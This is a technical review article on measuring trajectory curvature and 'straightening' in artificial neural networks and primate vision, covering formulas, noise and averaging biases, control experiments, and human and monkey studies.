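# Trajectory curvature and straightening in neural networks as signs of reliable computation

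## What a representation trajectory is and why a straight one might matter

Trajectory curvature measures how sharply the internal state of a brain or an artificial neural network changes direction as it processes a sequence, such as the frames of a video or the words of a sentence. Neuroscientists began using it around 2018 to test the idea that the visual system transforms what the eye receives into a form that changes along nearly straight lines, because a straight line is easy to extrapolate. Researchers have since applied the same measurement to image classifiers, speech models and large language models. Some of them now treat straightness as a sign of good prediction, and a few treat it as a sign of robustness. Whether straightness indicates either is still disputed, partly because people use the same words for different paths.

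### Points and paths

For each input, a network layer produces a list of activation values. These values can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per value, and that point is the input's representation at that layer. Activity in a brain area can be described the same way, with one coordinate for each recorded neuron. *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (Hénaff, Bai and colleagues, 2021) also does this for raw video, using the brightness of each pixel as a coordinate, so a frame is a point and a clip is a series of points.

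Suppose a camera has three pixels in a row, and a bright spot crosses them from left to right, one pixel per frame. The three frames are the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Joined in order, they form a path with a corner at the middle frame.

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, illustrate the idea for text with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 XL, the largest model they studied, represents each token as 1,600 numbers and recomputes those numbers at each of its 48 layers. At any one layer, the sentence is therefore a sequence of points, one per token, in a 1,600-dimensional space. The model mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the point for "fox" reflects "The quick brown" and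 would be in a different place if different words came before it.

### Three kinds of path

Researchers draw at least three different paths through such spaces.

- A *sequence trajectory* stays at one layer and moves from one frame or token to the next. The fox sentence traces one at every layer.
- A *layer trajectory* follows one input through the depth of the network: the point for "fox" after the first layer, after the second, and so on to the last.
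- A *generation trajectory* is the path of a language model's states while it writes its own output, token by token, step by step or turn by turn.

The phrase "straightening across layers" causes most of the confusion. Hosseini and Fedorenko measured sequence trajectories. They computed a sentence's curvature separately at each of 48 layers and found that it falls towards the middle of the network. Each trajectory runs from token to token within one layer, not from layer to layer. Yet *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) groups this result with studies that follow a single token through the layers.

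The slip matters because a bend in a layer trajectory can mean something quite different. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured layer trajectories for short prompts in three small language models. The trajectories for analogy and reasoning prompts turned by 41 to 48 degrees per layer on average, compared with 15 to 18 degrees for prompts that differed only in wording. They interpret the extra bending as a sign of more complex computation. If they are right, a straight layer trajectory mostly means that the prompt needed only simple computation, and it would be odd to treat that as a sign of quality.

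He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured both kinds of trajectory in Qwen3-4B as it processed written stories. Both were straighter at the last word of a sentence than just after it. This is some evidence of a connection, but it comes from a single model on English narratives, and the two measures use different information. The turn at a word in a sequence trajectory depends on the following word, which at a sentence end belongs to the next sentence, while the layer trajectory is complete once the model has processed the word. The researchers also rescaled the activations for the sequence measure but not for the layer measure.

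Because a turn depends on the next token, anyone who hopes to use it as an early warning has to wait one token or use earlier turns. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) averages the three most recent turns completed by the current token.

A generation trajectory, like a sequence trajectory, follows the states at one layer from token to token, but the model produces the tokens itself. Hosseini and Fedorenko gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of 5,815 human sentences and had it generate the next seven, always taking the most probable one. From about the seventh layer onwards, the model's continuations followed straighter paths than the human originals. Curvature therefore differed depending on whether a person or the model wrote the words, even though the model, layers and formula were the same.

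Length is a second complication, because models give longer answers to harder problems, and the extra steps alone make a path less direct from start to finish. When Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for length, the relation between difficulty and directness changed sign in programming, mathematics and logic problems. Layer trajectories within one model avoid this problem because every input passes through the same number of layers. A result about one kind of path therefore has to be shown again for another kind before anyone can rely on it there.

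### Measuring the bend

Write x(t) for the state at position t, and v(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) for the step that leads to it. The curvature at x(t) is the angle between the step that arrives there and the step that leaves:

c(t) = arccos( v(t) · v(t+1) / ( ‖v(t)‖ × ‖v(t+1)‖ ) )

The dot means the dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results), and the double bars mean length. The path's curvature is the average of these angles along it. Hénaff and colleagues used this formula for video frames, and Hosseini and Fedorenko applied it to tokens.

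A trajectory through the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) in the plane has two steps. The first is (1, 0), with length 1, and the second is (1, 1), with length √2, or about 1.41. Their dot product is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. Dividing this by the product of the lengths gives about 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees, so the angle between the steps is 45 degrees. If the third point were (2, 0), the angle would be 0 degrees. It would be 90 degrees if the third point were (1, 1), and 180 degrees, the maximum, if the trajectory returned to (0, 0).

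The angle doesn't depend on the size of the path, so it is still 45 degrees if all the coordinates are multiplied by ten. Hénaff (2018) considers this an advantage in *Testing a mechanism for temporal prediction in perceptual, neural, and machine representations*, because it lets the measure compare pixels with perception even though the two share no unit. Some studies report other measures. The one used by He and colleagues is one minus the cosine, which is 0.29 for the three points above. Gjølbye and colleagues divide the straight-line distance between the endpoints by the distance travelled, which gives 0.93. They also use Menger curvature, the inverse of the radius of the circle through three successive points, which does depend on size and falls to a tenth when the path is enlarged tenfold.

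For the bright spot, the two steps are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and each has length √2, so the angle between them is 120 degrees. Although the spot moves at a steady pace, its path in pixel space turns as sharply as one would expect from three unrelated frames.

### The straightening hypothesis

The simplest way to predict the next state is to repeat the last step:

next = current + last step = 2 × current − previous

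This method, linear extrapolation, predicts (2, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 0). If the path goes to (2, 1) instead, the prediction misses by a distance of 1. Hénaff measures this error as the length of the difference between successive steps and reports it as a percentage of the average step length.

For the bright spot, the rule wrongly predicts (−1, 2, 0): negative brightness in the first pixel, double brightness in the second, and no light in the third, where the spot actually goes. If we instead describe the same clip by a single number, the spot's position, the states are 1, 2 and 3, and extrapolating from the first two gives exactly 3.

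Hénaff's thesis proposed that the brain transforms visual input from natural scenes so that its path through time becomes straighter and can be predicted by linear extrapolation. This is the temporal straightening hypothesis. Part of the motivation is that visual signals take on the order of 100 milliseconds to travel from the retina to the areas that make decisions and control movement, so without prediction, the brain would place a moving car metres behind its true position. Hénaff and colleagues add that pixels are a poor starting point for extrapolation. Inertia makes the motion of physical objects locally smooth, but a pixel's brightness jumps when a sharp edge passes over it.

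The straightening proposal is more specific than information theory and less specific than predictive coding, two older approaches. Information theory can measure how much information neural activity contains about the future, but it doesn't provide a method for using that information. Predictive coding proposes a specific circuit, in which higher brain areas send down predictions and the brain subtracts them from the incoming signal. Straightening specifies the method of prediction but leaves open what the neurons represent, so researchers could easily apply it to artificial networks. Experiments on human observers and on monkey visual cortex found straightening for natural video clips, and *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has since looked for it in people listening to stories.

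In Hosseini and Fedorenko's version for language, a model predicts the next word by predicting its next internal state and then converting that state into a word. King and colleagues infer that the next state should be easy to predict where the path is straight, and that the model should be less sure where the path bends.

Accurate linear extrapolation requires steps of equal length as well as low curvature. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (5, 0) lie on a straight line, but extrapolating from the first two gives (2, 0), which misses the third by 3. A trajectory can also be predictable without being straight. A point moving around a circle at constant speed is always turning, yet a fixed rotation predicts its next position exactly, and a large network can surely learn more complicated rules than that.

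A harder problem, which Hosseini and Fedorenko raise themselves, is that a path may be straight without the network using its straightness. Some context in text, such as the topic, changes slowly, and a model that tracks it will have states that drift slowly and fairly straight, whether or not anything extrapolates from them. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) favors this explanation. It finds that the states carry the recent direction of the text, but that almost no direction persists from one word to the next at the layer that makes the prediction. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) instead treats straightening as a stand-in for predictive processing, partly because Gemma-2-27B straightened natural passages more than random text. That comparison cannot separate the two explanations,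 because random text lacks slowly changing context as well as predictable structure.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

If a network does extrapolate along straight lines, it would be good at predicting its own next state on the kind of sequence that was measured. "Reliable computation" involves at least four other claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One form of reliability is a steady output under random noise and under adversarial changes, which are small alterations that an attacker chooses to cause errors. *Learning robust neural representations by straightening natural videos* (Niu, Simoncelli and Savin, 2024) proposed straightening as a training objective for this purpose, and *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (Toosi and Issa, 2022) connected straight movie paths with robust image networks. Straight paths don't guarantee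 robustness, however, because curvature describes movement from one natural frame to the next, whereas an attacker pushes the input in whichever direction does the most harm, which may be far from the path.

Hénaff argues that straightening might improve generalization, meaning accuracy on new data. Objects tend to stay in view for a while, so a clip's path runs through different views of the same object. Straightening many such paths might gather the views of each object into a simple, flat region, which a classifier could separate from the regions of other objects without millions of labelled examples. The argument is plausible, but confirming it requires measuring test accuracy.

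A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are correct. King and colleagues relate curvature to next-token entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that puts 99% on the first and 1% on the second has about 0.08 bits. The entropy would be the same if the token given 99% were a wrong date, so a link between straight paths and low entropy shows only that straightness is related to confidence.

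Last, a reliable system should detect unfamiliar inputs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) considers images whose true classes were absent from training. A classifier should abstain on these or show high uncertainty, but modern networks often give a confident wrong label. Good calibration on familiar photographs does not prevent this. Curvature would help if unfamiliar sequences traced more curved paths than familiar ones, and the difference were large enough to tell individual cases apart.

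Park and colleagues detect unfamiliar images using the curvature of a loss surface, which is unrelated to the angles along a trajectory. The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on given data. Plotted against the network's parameters, it forms a surface, and the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, describes how strongly that surface bends at a given point. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the bend in the most curved direction) averaged about 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on images of somewhat similar content and 3,417 on very different ones. Their detector, FOLD, avoids the full calculation by measuring how a related function of the class scores bends as the network's final features change. It needs only a single still image and measures no turn between successive states, so its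 values, unlike angles in degrees, can exceed 180. Low curvature is the desired result in both lines of research, but neither result supports the other, because a network could have a flat loss surface and curved trajectories, or the reverse.

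## How noise, averaging and sampling change measured curvature

A curvature of 90 degrees can come from a random walk, a perfectly straight path with added noise, or unrelated points after smoothing. An angle therefore means little without knowing what the same measurement gives when there is nothing to predict. Calculations below without a named source come from the angle formula, not from a published study.

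### Chance values

If three successive states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the path turns by 120 degrees on average at the second state. The states form a triangle, whose interior angles add up to 180 degrees. Each angle averages 60 degrees because the order of the states is random, and the turn is 180 degrees minus the interior angle at the second state. This average is the same in any number of dimensions, but individual turns can differ from it. In one dimension, a third of the turns are 0 degrees and the rest are 180, while in a space with hundreds of independent coordinates almost every turn is close to 120.

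The first layer of a language model comes close to this case. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning, found that different tokens start as nearly perpendicular vectors, much like random ones. Perpendicular states of similar length form triangles with nearly equal sides, so the path starts with a curvature of about 120 degrees. The study also found that a repeated token starts at the same point as before, so in "again and again" the path turns by 180 degrees at "and". Studies that report straightening relative to the first layer are therefore probably measuring a fall from the value for unrelated points.

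In a random walk, each state depends on the one before, but the steps are independent. Each step is as likely to point backwards along the previous one as forwards, so the average angle between them is 90 degrees. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, built a baseline for layer trajectories this way by keeping the length of every step and randomizing its direction. In the large version of BERT, an older language model, 527 of 2,300 turns were below 80 degrees and 106 were above 100, while the random paths had no turns in either range. They conclude that chance and high dimensionality cannot explain the turns. However, the baseline may be too weak, because its random directions spread evenly over all dimensions. If a network's steps lie mostly in a few dimensions, the angles between them will vary widely even if the steps are independent.

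The wrong baseline can make unrelated points look organized. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* fitted a line to three successive states of GPT-2 and compared its direction with the next step. At the middle layer, the cosine, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.44, against 0.029 for random vectors in 768 dimensions. Random vectors are the wrong baseline because the line and the next step share a state. A line fitted to three equally spaced states runs in the direction of third − first, and the next step is fourth − third. If all four states are unrelated, the shared one makes the cosine −0.5, or 0.5 without the sign. For a line through five states, the same calculation gives 0.45, and the measured value was 0.39. Both measured values are slightly lower than unrelated states would produce, so they don't show that direction carries over, and the path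 may well be doubling back.

### What noise does to a straight path

Suppose the true path is straight, with steps of length d, and every measured state contains a random error of length s. In a high-dimensional space, these errors are nearly perpendicular to the path and to each other. The measured steps on either side of a state are

- true step + middle error − first error
- true step + last error − middle error

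The middle error has a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other, so it contributes −s² to the dot product. Each step also contains two errors, which add 2s² to its squared length. Hence

cos(angle) = (d² − s²) / (d² + 2s²)

Without noise, a straight path has a cosine of 1 and an angle of 0 degrees. When the error length s is half the step length d, the cosine is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. The angle reaches 90 degrees when s equals d, and as the noise grows further, it approaches 120 degrees, the angle for unrelated points. Even an error one-tenth as long as the step makes a straight path appear to turn by 14 degrees.

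Noise also pulls the measured angle towards 120 degrees when the true path bends. Two brain areas with identical paths will look different if one recording is noisier, and two areas with different paths will look alike if both recordings are very noisy. Xu and colleagues had the second problem with fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. Measured directly, the paths in four areas all turned by more than 100 degrees, with no clear difference between areas. Averaging ten repetitions of the stimulus shortens the error by a factor of about 3.2, but a straight path with s = d still appears to turn by 41 degrees. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, ten repetitions reduced the bias without removing it.

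The formula also assumes that the errors in different coordinates are independent, but neurons tend to fluctuate together. When Hénaff and colleagues ignored this in analysing their recordings from monkey visual cortex, the estimated curvature changed greatly, rising for some recordings and falling for others.

Artificial networks have no measurement noise, but some contain noise by design. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) examined an image network whose front end imitates visual cortex, including its random variability. Curvature fell until the stage that adds the noise, then jumped far above the curvature of the pixels. Switching the noise off reduced the later curvature but did not eliminate the rise.

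### Averaging straightens without predicting

Smoothing lowers curvature even when the points are unrelated noise. A moving average replaces each point with the average of the latest w points, so each step in the smoothed series is (point added − point dropped)/w. When w is two or more, consecutive steps add and drop different points, so the steps are unrelated and the angle between them falls from 120 degrees to 90. Increasing w beyond two doesn't lower it further.

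A second round of averaging does straighten the path. The cosine between successive steps becomes (2w − 3)/(2w), which gives an angle of about 76 degrees for a window of two, 46 for a window of five and 32 for a window of ten. This matters for language models because attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, takes weighted averages at every layer. A model could learn which earlier tokens to average, for example to keep track of the topic, and its paths would straighten with depth even if no layer extrapolated anything. Linear extrapolation would work fairly well on such a path because neighboring windows share most of their points, but it would only recover what the window already contained, and the next input would be as unpredictable as before.

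Xu and colleagues derived a related result for a simple random process in which each state is a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise:

angle = arccos((φ − 1)/2)

The angle is 120 degrees when φ is 0, about 104 at 0.5, 93 at 0.9 and 90 at 1. To get around the noise in fMRI, the researchers estimated φ for each brain area and converted it into an angle. In one listener, the angle was 96.5 degrees in the auditory cortex and 92.7 in the prefrontal cortex, corresponding to φ of about 0.77 and 0.91. They present the link between slow responses and straight paths as a discovery. The link is useful, but it also means that their indirect measure can't distinguish an area that straightens speech to predict it from one that merely responds more slowly.

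The same holds for any path that hovers around a fixed average. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of a state with the states one and two steps earlier, the typical turn in high dimensions follows from

cos(angle) = (2r₁ − 1 − r₂) / (2(1 − r₁))

Curvature then summarizes short-range smoothness, and all processes with the same two correlations have the same curvature, whether or not they make predictions.

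### Frame rate, projections and large coordinates

Recording a path less often can raise or lower its measured curvature. A point that moves around a circle by 10 degrees per frame turns by 10 degrees at each step, or by 30 if only every third frame is kept. On a straight path with noise equal in length to the step, keeping every other frame doubles the step but not the noise, so the turning angle falls from 90 degrees to 60.

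For WavLM, a neural network trained on speech, Xu and colleagues found that slower sampling raised curvature at every layer, including the earliest. The decline from early to late layers appeared at every sampling rate, which is why they rely on the decline and not on the absolute angles. Hénaff and colleagues compared two frame rates and report that pixel curvature largely stayed the same, with a correlation of 0.91 across clips. (A correlation that high shows that the same clips remained the most curved, but the angles could still have shifted together.)

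Ecologists have the same difficulty with tracked animals. *Scale dependence in hidden Markov models for animal movement* (2025) simulated animals that tend to keep their direction but are drawn to a central place. The average turn changed from zero to a reversal when the interval between recorded positions went from short to long.

Researchers measuring curvature in text have to choose what counts as one time step. He and colleagues averaged the tokens of each word into one state. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) used one state per sentence and discarded the smallest steps, and *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) used one state per conversation turn. Angles from studies with different time steps can't be compared directly, even when the formula is the same.

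Reducing the number of dimensions can hide curvature. A common method is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. One of the clips used by Hénaff and colleagues turned by 83 degrees in its full pixel space but by only 34 in the first two components, while the corresponding neural path turned by 19 degrees in both. The projection shrank the difference between clip and neural path from 64 degrees to 15. The effect is more extreme for a random walk in a space with far more dimensions than steps. The walk turns by about 90 degrees at every step, but its first two components trace a smooth parabola. The 40 components in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* capture only about half of the variance, so much of the turning could lie outside them. Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the angles. Harrington and colleagues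 recomputed curvature with 2, 5, 10 and 100 components, and each time it was higher in a standard image network than in an adversarially trained one.

A few very large coordinates can have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 coordinates vary independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. The path through these coordinates alone turns by 120 degrees. If we add one coordinate that rises by 20 at every token, d is 20 and s is about 3.2. The noise formula then gives 22 degrees, so a single coordinate makes the path look almost straight.

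He and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every coordinate to the same spread within each story, but this gives unimportant coordinates as much weight as important ones. Large coordinates may also explain an odd result in the last layer of GPT-2. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* found that the sign-free cosine there was 0.54 whether measured one, two or three words further ahead. Real momentum should fade with distance. If a few coordinates dominate, all steps lie along nearly the same axis, forwards or backwards, and the value need not fade.

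### Other measures of straightness

Several measures compete with the average angle. The table gives their values for seven states in a high-dimensional space.

| Measure | Straight line, equal steps | Random walk | Unrelated points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average angle | 0° | 90° | 120° |
| Cosine of the angle | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Menger curvature, unit-length steps | 0 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Effective dimensionality | 1 | 2.3 | 6 |
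| Elongation | 1 | 0.74 | 0 |
| End-to-end distance over path length | 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

*Geometry of Divergence* uses "temporal curvature" for the cosine between successive steps, so a higher value means a straighter path. Harrington and colleagues point out that cosine similarity between states is a different quantity from cosine similarity between steps. Adding the same large vector to every state makes all the states nearly parallel but leaves every turn unchanged.

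*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* computes Menger curvature after rescaling every step to length 1 and treats the result as a complementary measure to the angle. Menger curvature is the inverse of the radius of the circle through three consecutive points. If two unit steps are separated by a turn of size θ, their end points are 2 cos(θ/2) apart, and the circle's radius is that distance divided by 2 sin θ, which simplifies to 1/(2 sin(θ/2)). Menger curvature is therefore 2 sin(θ/2), which depends only on the angle and adds no new information. In a test where the model read random walks through a grid of words, more context increased straightness by 0.75 standard deviations when measured by the angle and by 1.39 when measured by Menger curvature. The larger figure must come from the different weighting of small and large turns or from some difference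 in procedure, so it isn't a second confirmation.

If the steps are equal in length, the same expression, 2 sin(θ/2), gives the error of linear extrapolation as a multiple of the step length. At 60 degrees it is 1, which is also the error from predicting no change, so extrapolation is useful only at smaller angles. If a network straightens its paths from 120 degrees to 90, the extrapolation error is still 41% larger than the error from predicting no change.

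On raw states, Menger curvature is 2 sin(θ/2) divided by the step length. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) considers this sensitivity to distance an advantage, but it is a serious drawback when comparing layers. Residual-stream vectors tend to grow with depth, and longer steps lower the curvature even if the path keeps the same shape. Gjølbye and colleagues instead report how much Menger curvature varies along a path, which is zero for a perfect circle even though the circle turns constantly. Extrapolation error measured in plain distance units also grows with step length, so *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* checked it against step size and found a correlation of only 0.16.

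Effective dimensionality, (Σλ)²/Σλ², and elongation, 1 − λ₂/λ₁, are calculated from the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the states along their principal components. Neither depends on the order of the states, so a path that jumps back and forth along a line gets the same perfect scores as one that moves steadily along it. These measures can support a claim that the states lie near a line, but not that the path follows it.

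Directness, the end-to-end distance divided by the path length, depends on order and describes the path as a whole. It can be low even when most turns are flat. Large BERT had five times as many flat turns as sharp ones, but Di Sipio and colleagues found that its layer paths were 10.1 times as long as the distance between their ends, compared with 4.7 times for their random paths. Many gentle turns in a consistent direction could cause this by bringing a path back towards its start.

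### Straight paths without content

A network can have very straight paths by discarding its input. If it gives the same output for every frame, extrapolation is perfect, but the steps have zero length and the angle is undefined. Researchers usually leave out such steps, as Xu and colleagues do. When steps are tiny, even slight noise pushes their angle towards 120 degrees, and Hénaff and colleagues excluded very small neural paths as unreliable. A network can also output only the frame number, in equal steps along one axis. Its curvature is then 0 degrees for every video, but its output doesn't distinguish a car from a tree. Training a network for straightness therefore requires a second objective that keeps the outputs for different inputs apart.

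### Controls for a sound study

An untrained copy of the network shows whether the architecture alone straightens paths. Xu and colleagues found that curvature fell by roughly 40 degrees from early to late layers in trained WavLM but did not fall in the untrained network. This rules out the architecture alone as the cause, but not learned averaging, because the untrained copy has not yet learned what to average. One could test for learned averaging by smoothing the first-layer states with windows of various lengths, once or several times, and checking whether their curvature then matches that of the deeper layers.

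A shuffling control has to shuffle the input and run the network again. Shuffling the recorded states is pointless because, by the triangle argument, any set of distinct states in random order has an average curvature of 120 degrees. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* used random text made by shuffling the tokens of each passage before running the model. Xu and colleagues used a graded series of inputs, which is more informative. WavLM straightened reversed speech less than normal speech, scrambled speech much less, and white noise least. Their scrambled speech contains the same frequencies at the same strengths as the original, so the smoothness of the raw sound wave can't explain the difference between the two. The slow rise and fall of loudness might, since scrambling disrupts that as well.

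The best control for noise is a simulation with the same noise and a known path. Hénaff and colleagues simulated neurons that matched the recorded ones in every respect except that their path had the curvature of the pixels, and then estimated the curvature of both in the same way. The method's error is the difference between the simulated neurons' known curvature and the estimate. For one artificial sequence with a pixel curvature of 1 degree, the estimates for the simulated neurons averaged 6 degrees. Xu and colleagues instead sorted their fMRI measurements into three groups by signal quality, and the indirect estimate of curvature declined from auditory to prefrontal cortex in all three.

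Paths should also have the same number of steps. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* compared seven-token windows early and late in a text, which varied the amount of preceding context but kept the number of steps fixed. Seven tokens give only five angles, so a stable average requires many windows. The number of steps matters most for directness, which for a random walk is about one over the square root of that number. A random walk scores about 0.2 over 25 steps and 0.1 over 100, so a model that writes four times as much would look half as direct even if it moved in the same way.

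## Straightening in human perception and the visual cortex

Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Eero Simoncelli first tested the straightening hypothesis on people in 2019. Nobody can directly observe a person's internal representation of a video frame, so they reconstructed the path of these representations across frames from the mistakes people make when they try to tell frames apart.

### Inferring a path from mistakes

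The more easily people can tell two frames apart, the farther apart the frames' representations must be. The distances between all pairs of representations determine the shape of the path. The distance from the first frame to the third equals the sum of the two steps between them if the path is straight, and is less if the path is curved.

On each trial, an observer saw three images for 200 milliseconds each, with half-second gaps. The first and last were different frames from the same clip, and the middle one was identical to one of them. The observer pressed a button to indicate which image was the odd one out. Each observer did 1,000 trials per clip, or about 18 for each of the 55 pairs among its 11 frames.

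To turn scores into distances, the researchers assumed that every viewing adds random noise of the same size in all directions. If d is the distance between two frames, measured in standard deviations of that noise, then

proportion correct = Φ(d/√2) × Φ(d/2) + Φ(−d/√2) × Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. (The full model also allows for lapses of attention.) Suppose neighboring frames are one unit apart, so that observers are right 60% of the time. For frames two steps apart, they should be right 79% of the time if the path is straight, 68% if it turns by 90 degrees, and still only 60% if it turns by 120. Curvature therefore shows in how quickly performance improves as the frames get further apart in time.

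With 18 trials per pair, the scores are rough, and the single best-fitting path is biased towards a curvature of 90 degrees. The researchers instead estimated the average curvature that made the answers most probable across many candidate paths. They then checked the method on simulated observers whose internal paths were as curved as the path of the pixels. These observers matched the real ones in lapses and in their ability to tell neighboring frames apart.

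### Natural clips, fades and fog

The hypothesis makes different predictions for three types of sequence. Natural clips, which are curved in pixel space, should become straighter in perception. The researchers used 12 natural clips, which lasted about 300 milliseconds on average and included bees, a prairie and a person walking in front of a cyclist.

Artificial fades should become more curved. In a fade, the first frame of a clip dissolves into the last. Every pixel changes at a constant rate, so the path in pixel space is straight, but the middle frames look like double exposures, which don't occur in nature. An image that changes steadily in contrast, as if fog were coming in or lifting, also follows a straight path in pixel space, but it looks natural, so its path should stay fairly straight.

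| Sequence | Median change from pixels, people | Median change, simulated observers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural clips | −23° | +4° |
| Artificial fades | +53° | +29° |
| Contrast changes | +31° | +21° |

All three predictions held. In the cyclist clip, one observer's curvature was 8 degrees, compared with 99 in the pixels. The simulated observers are needed to interpret the other two rows, because estimation error can only add apparent curvature to a path that starts at 0 degrees. In the fades, this error alone added 29 degrees, so only about 24 of the 53 degrees reflect perception.

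The contrast changes are the weakest of the three controls. They gained some curvature, about 12 degrees more than in the simulations, but clearly less than the fades. The researchers attribute the difference to naturalness. Simplicity could also explain it, because a contrast change only rescales one picture, whereas a fade mixes two, and a nonlinear system has less opportunity to bend the simpler path. Testing an unnatural sequence as simple as the contrast change would distinguish between the two explanations.

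The team also tested whether models of vision would produce these results. A simple two-stage model of the early visual system straightened natural clips and bent the fades, though it straightened less than people did. Its first stage imitates the retina and the relay station behind it by comparing each spot with its surroundings and adjusting for local brightness and contrast. The second imitates cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. AlexNet, an image network trained to recognize objects, did not straighten any of the natural clips, and four more recent image networks made them more curved. *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration* (Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen, 2026) also reports that standard image networks do not straighten natural videos, but that some networks trained on video do.

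### Recordings from monkey visual cortex

These experiments don't show where in the brain the straightening happens. Hénaff and colleagues looked for it in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. They recorded seven groups of up to a few dozen neurons in four anesthetized macaques. They showed the animals 20 natural sequences, made from ten clips at two magnifications, and 20 matching fades.

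The monkeys saw the frames of all the clips shuffled together, each shown for 200 milliseconds and followed by a blank screen. The researchers then put the responses back into the clips' natural order. Shuffling rules out slow responses as the cause of any straightening, because the preceding frame usually came from a different clip. When input is continuous, slow responses can straighten paths considerably. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, groups of spiking neurons traced paths that turned by more than 100 degrees when their signals changed within about 10 milliseconds, but nearly straight paths when the signals changed over about a second. Shuffling also removed any contribution from neurons that detect motion, so the result concerns only how V1 transforms still images.

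As in the perceptual study, distance measured how easily two frames could be told apart, but here from the neurons' spikes. A neuron's response varies more when it fires more, so the same difference in spike count is harder to detect at higher firing rates. In the simplest case, a neuron with an average of λ spikes gets the coordinate 2√λ. A rise from 1 spike to 4 then covers the same distance as a rise from 100 to 121.

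Neurons also vary together from one presentation to the next, which neuroscientists call noise correlation. If two neurons become more excitable together, the shared fluctuation can hide a difference between frames that makes both fire more, but it hardly hides one that makes one neuron fire more and the other less. Correlated noise therefore shrinks some directions of the neural space relative to others, which changes the angles. In these recordings, the correlations mattered mainly when the researchers inferred the paths from the spikes. Leaving them out only when converting responses into distances made almost no difference.

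Hénaff and colleagues measured curvature relative to simulated neurons whose path was as curved as that of the pixels. For natural clips, the median difference was −9.9 degrees across 127 datasets, each consisting of one group of neurons and one clip. The path was significantly straighter than in the simulations in 23 of these datasets, compared with about three expected by chance. For the fades, the median difference was +24.4 degrees across 119 datasets. The direction of both effects is convincing, but their precision is harder to judge because the datasets share four animals and ten original clips and are far from independent.

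The effect also varied a lot between clips. V1 straightened dense textures such as the prairie most, and it didn't straighten a clip of a smile at all. These differences seem to be real properties of the clips, since the clips V1 straightened most at one magnification were also those it tended to straighten most at the other (a correlation of 0.80). For the fades, the correlation was only 0.23. That fits the view that V1 is adapted to natural change and that the bending of unnatural sequences is an erratic side effect.

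Straightening was stronger for clips that made the neurons fire more. An electrode array samples a tiny fraction of the neurons that respond to an image and probably misses those that respond most strongly, so the median of −9.9 degrees may understate the straightening in V1 as a whole.

### What the V1 model explains

To find the mechanism, Hénaff and colleagues fitted a standard three-operation model of V1 neurons to the neurons' responses to moving stripes and flashed bars, then applied it to the video frames.

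- *Filtering*: four filters look for stripes of the same orientation and width at the same place, but each is shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to the one before.
- *Pooling*: the model sets negative filter outputs to zero, squares the rest and adds them up with weights.
- *Divisive normalization*: it divides the sum by a measure of the image's overall contrast, plus a constant.

Putting all the weight on one filter gives a "simple cell", which responds to light and dark stripes only in particular positions. Weighting all four filters equally gives a "complex cell", which responds to stripes of the right orientation anywhere in its field.

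Pooling can straighten a path by removing fast fluctuations. As stripes slide across the visual field, the filter outputs follow cos p, sin p, −cos p and −sin p, where p is the stripes' position in the cycle. A simple cell switches on and off with every cycle. A complex cell adds the squared positive parts of these outputs, which always sum to cos² p + sin² p = 1, so its response stays constant until something slower changes, such as the pattern's orientation or strength. This pooling averages over positions in a single image, not over time.

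The researchers then removed parts of the model. Without normalization, or with only complex cells, it still predicted quite well which clips V1 would straighten. With only simple cells, its predictions became much worse, so pooling matters most.

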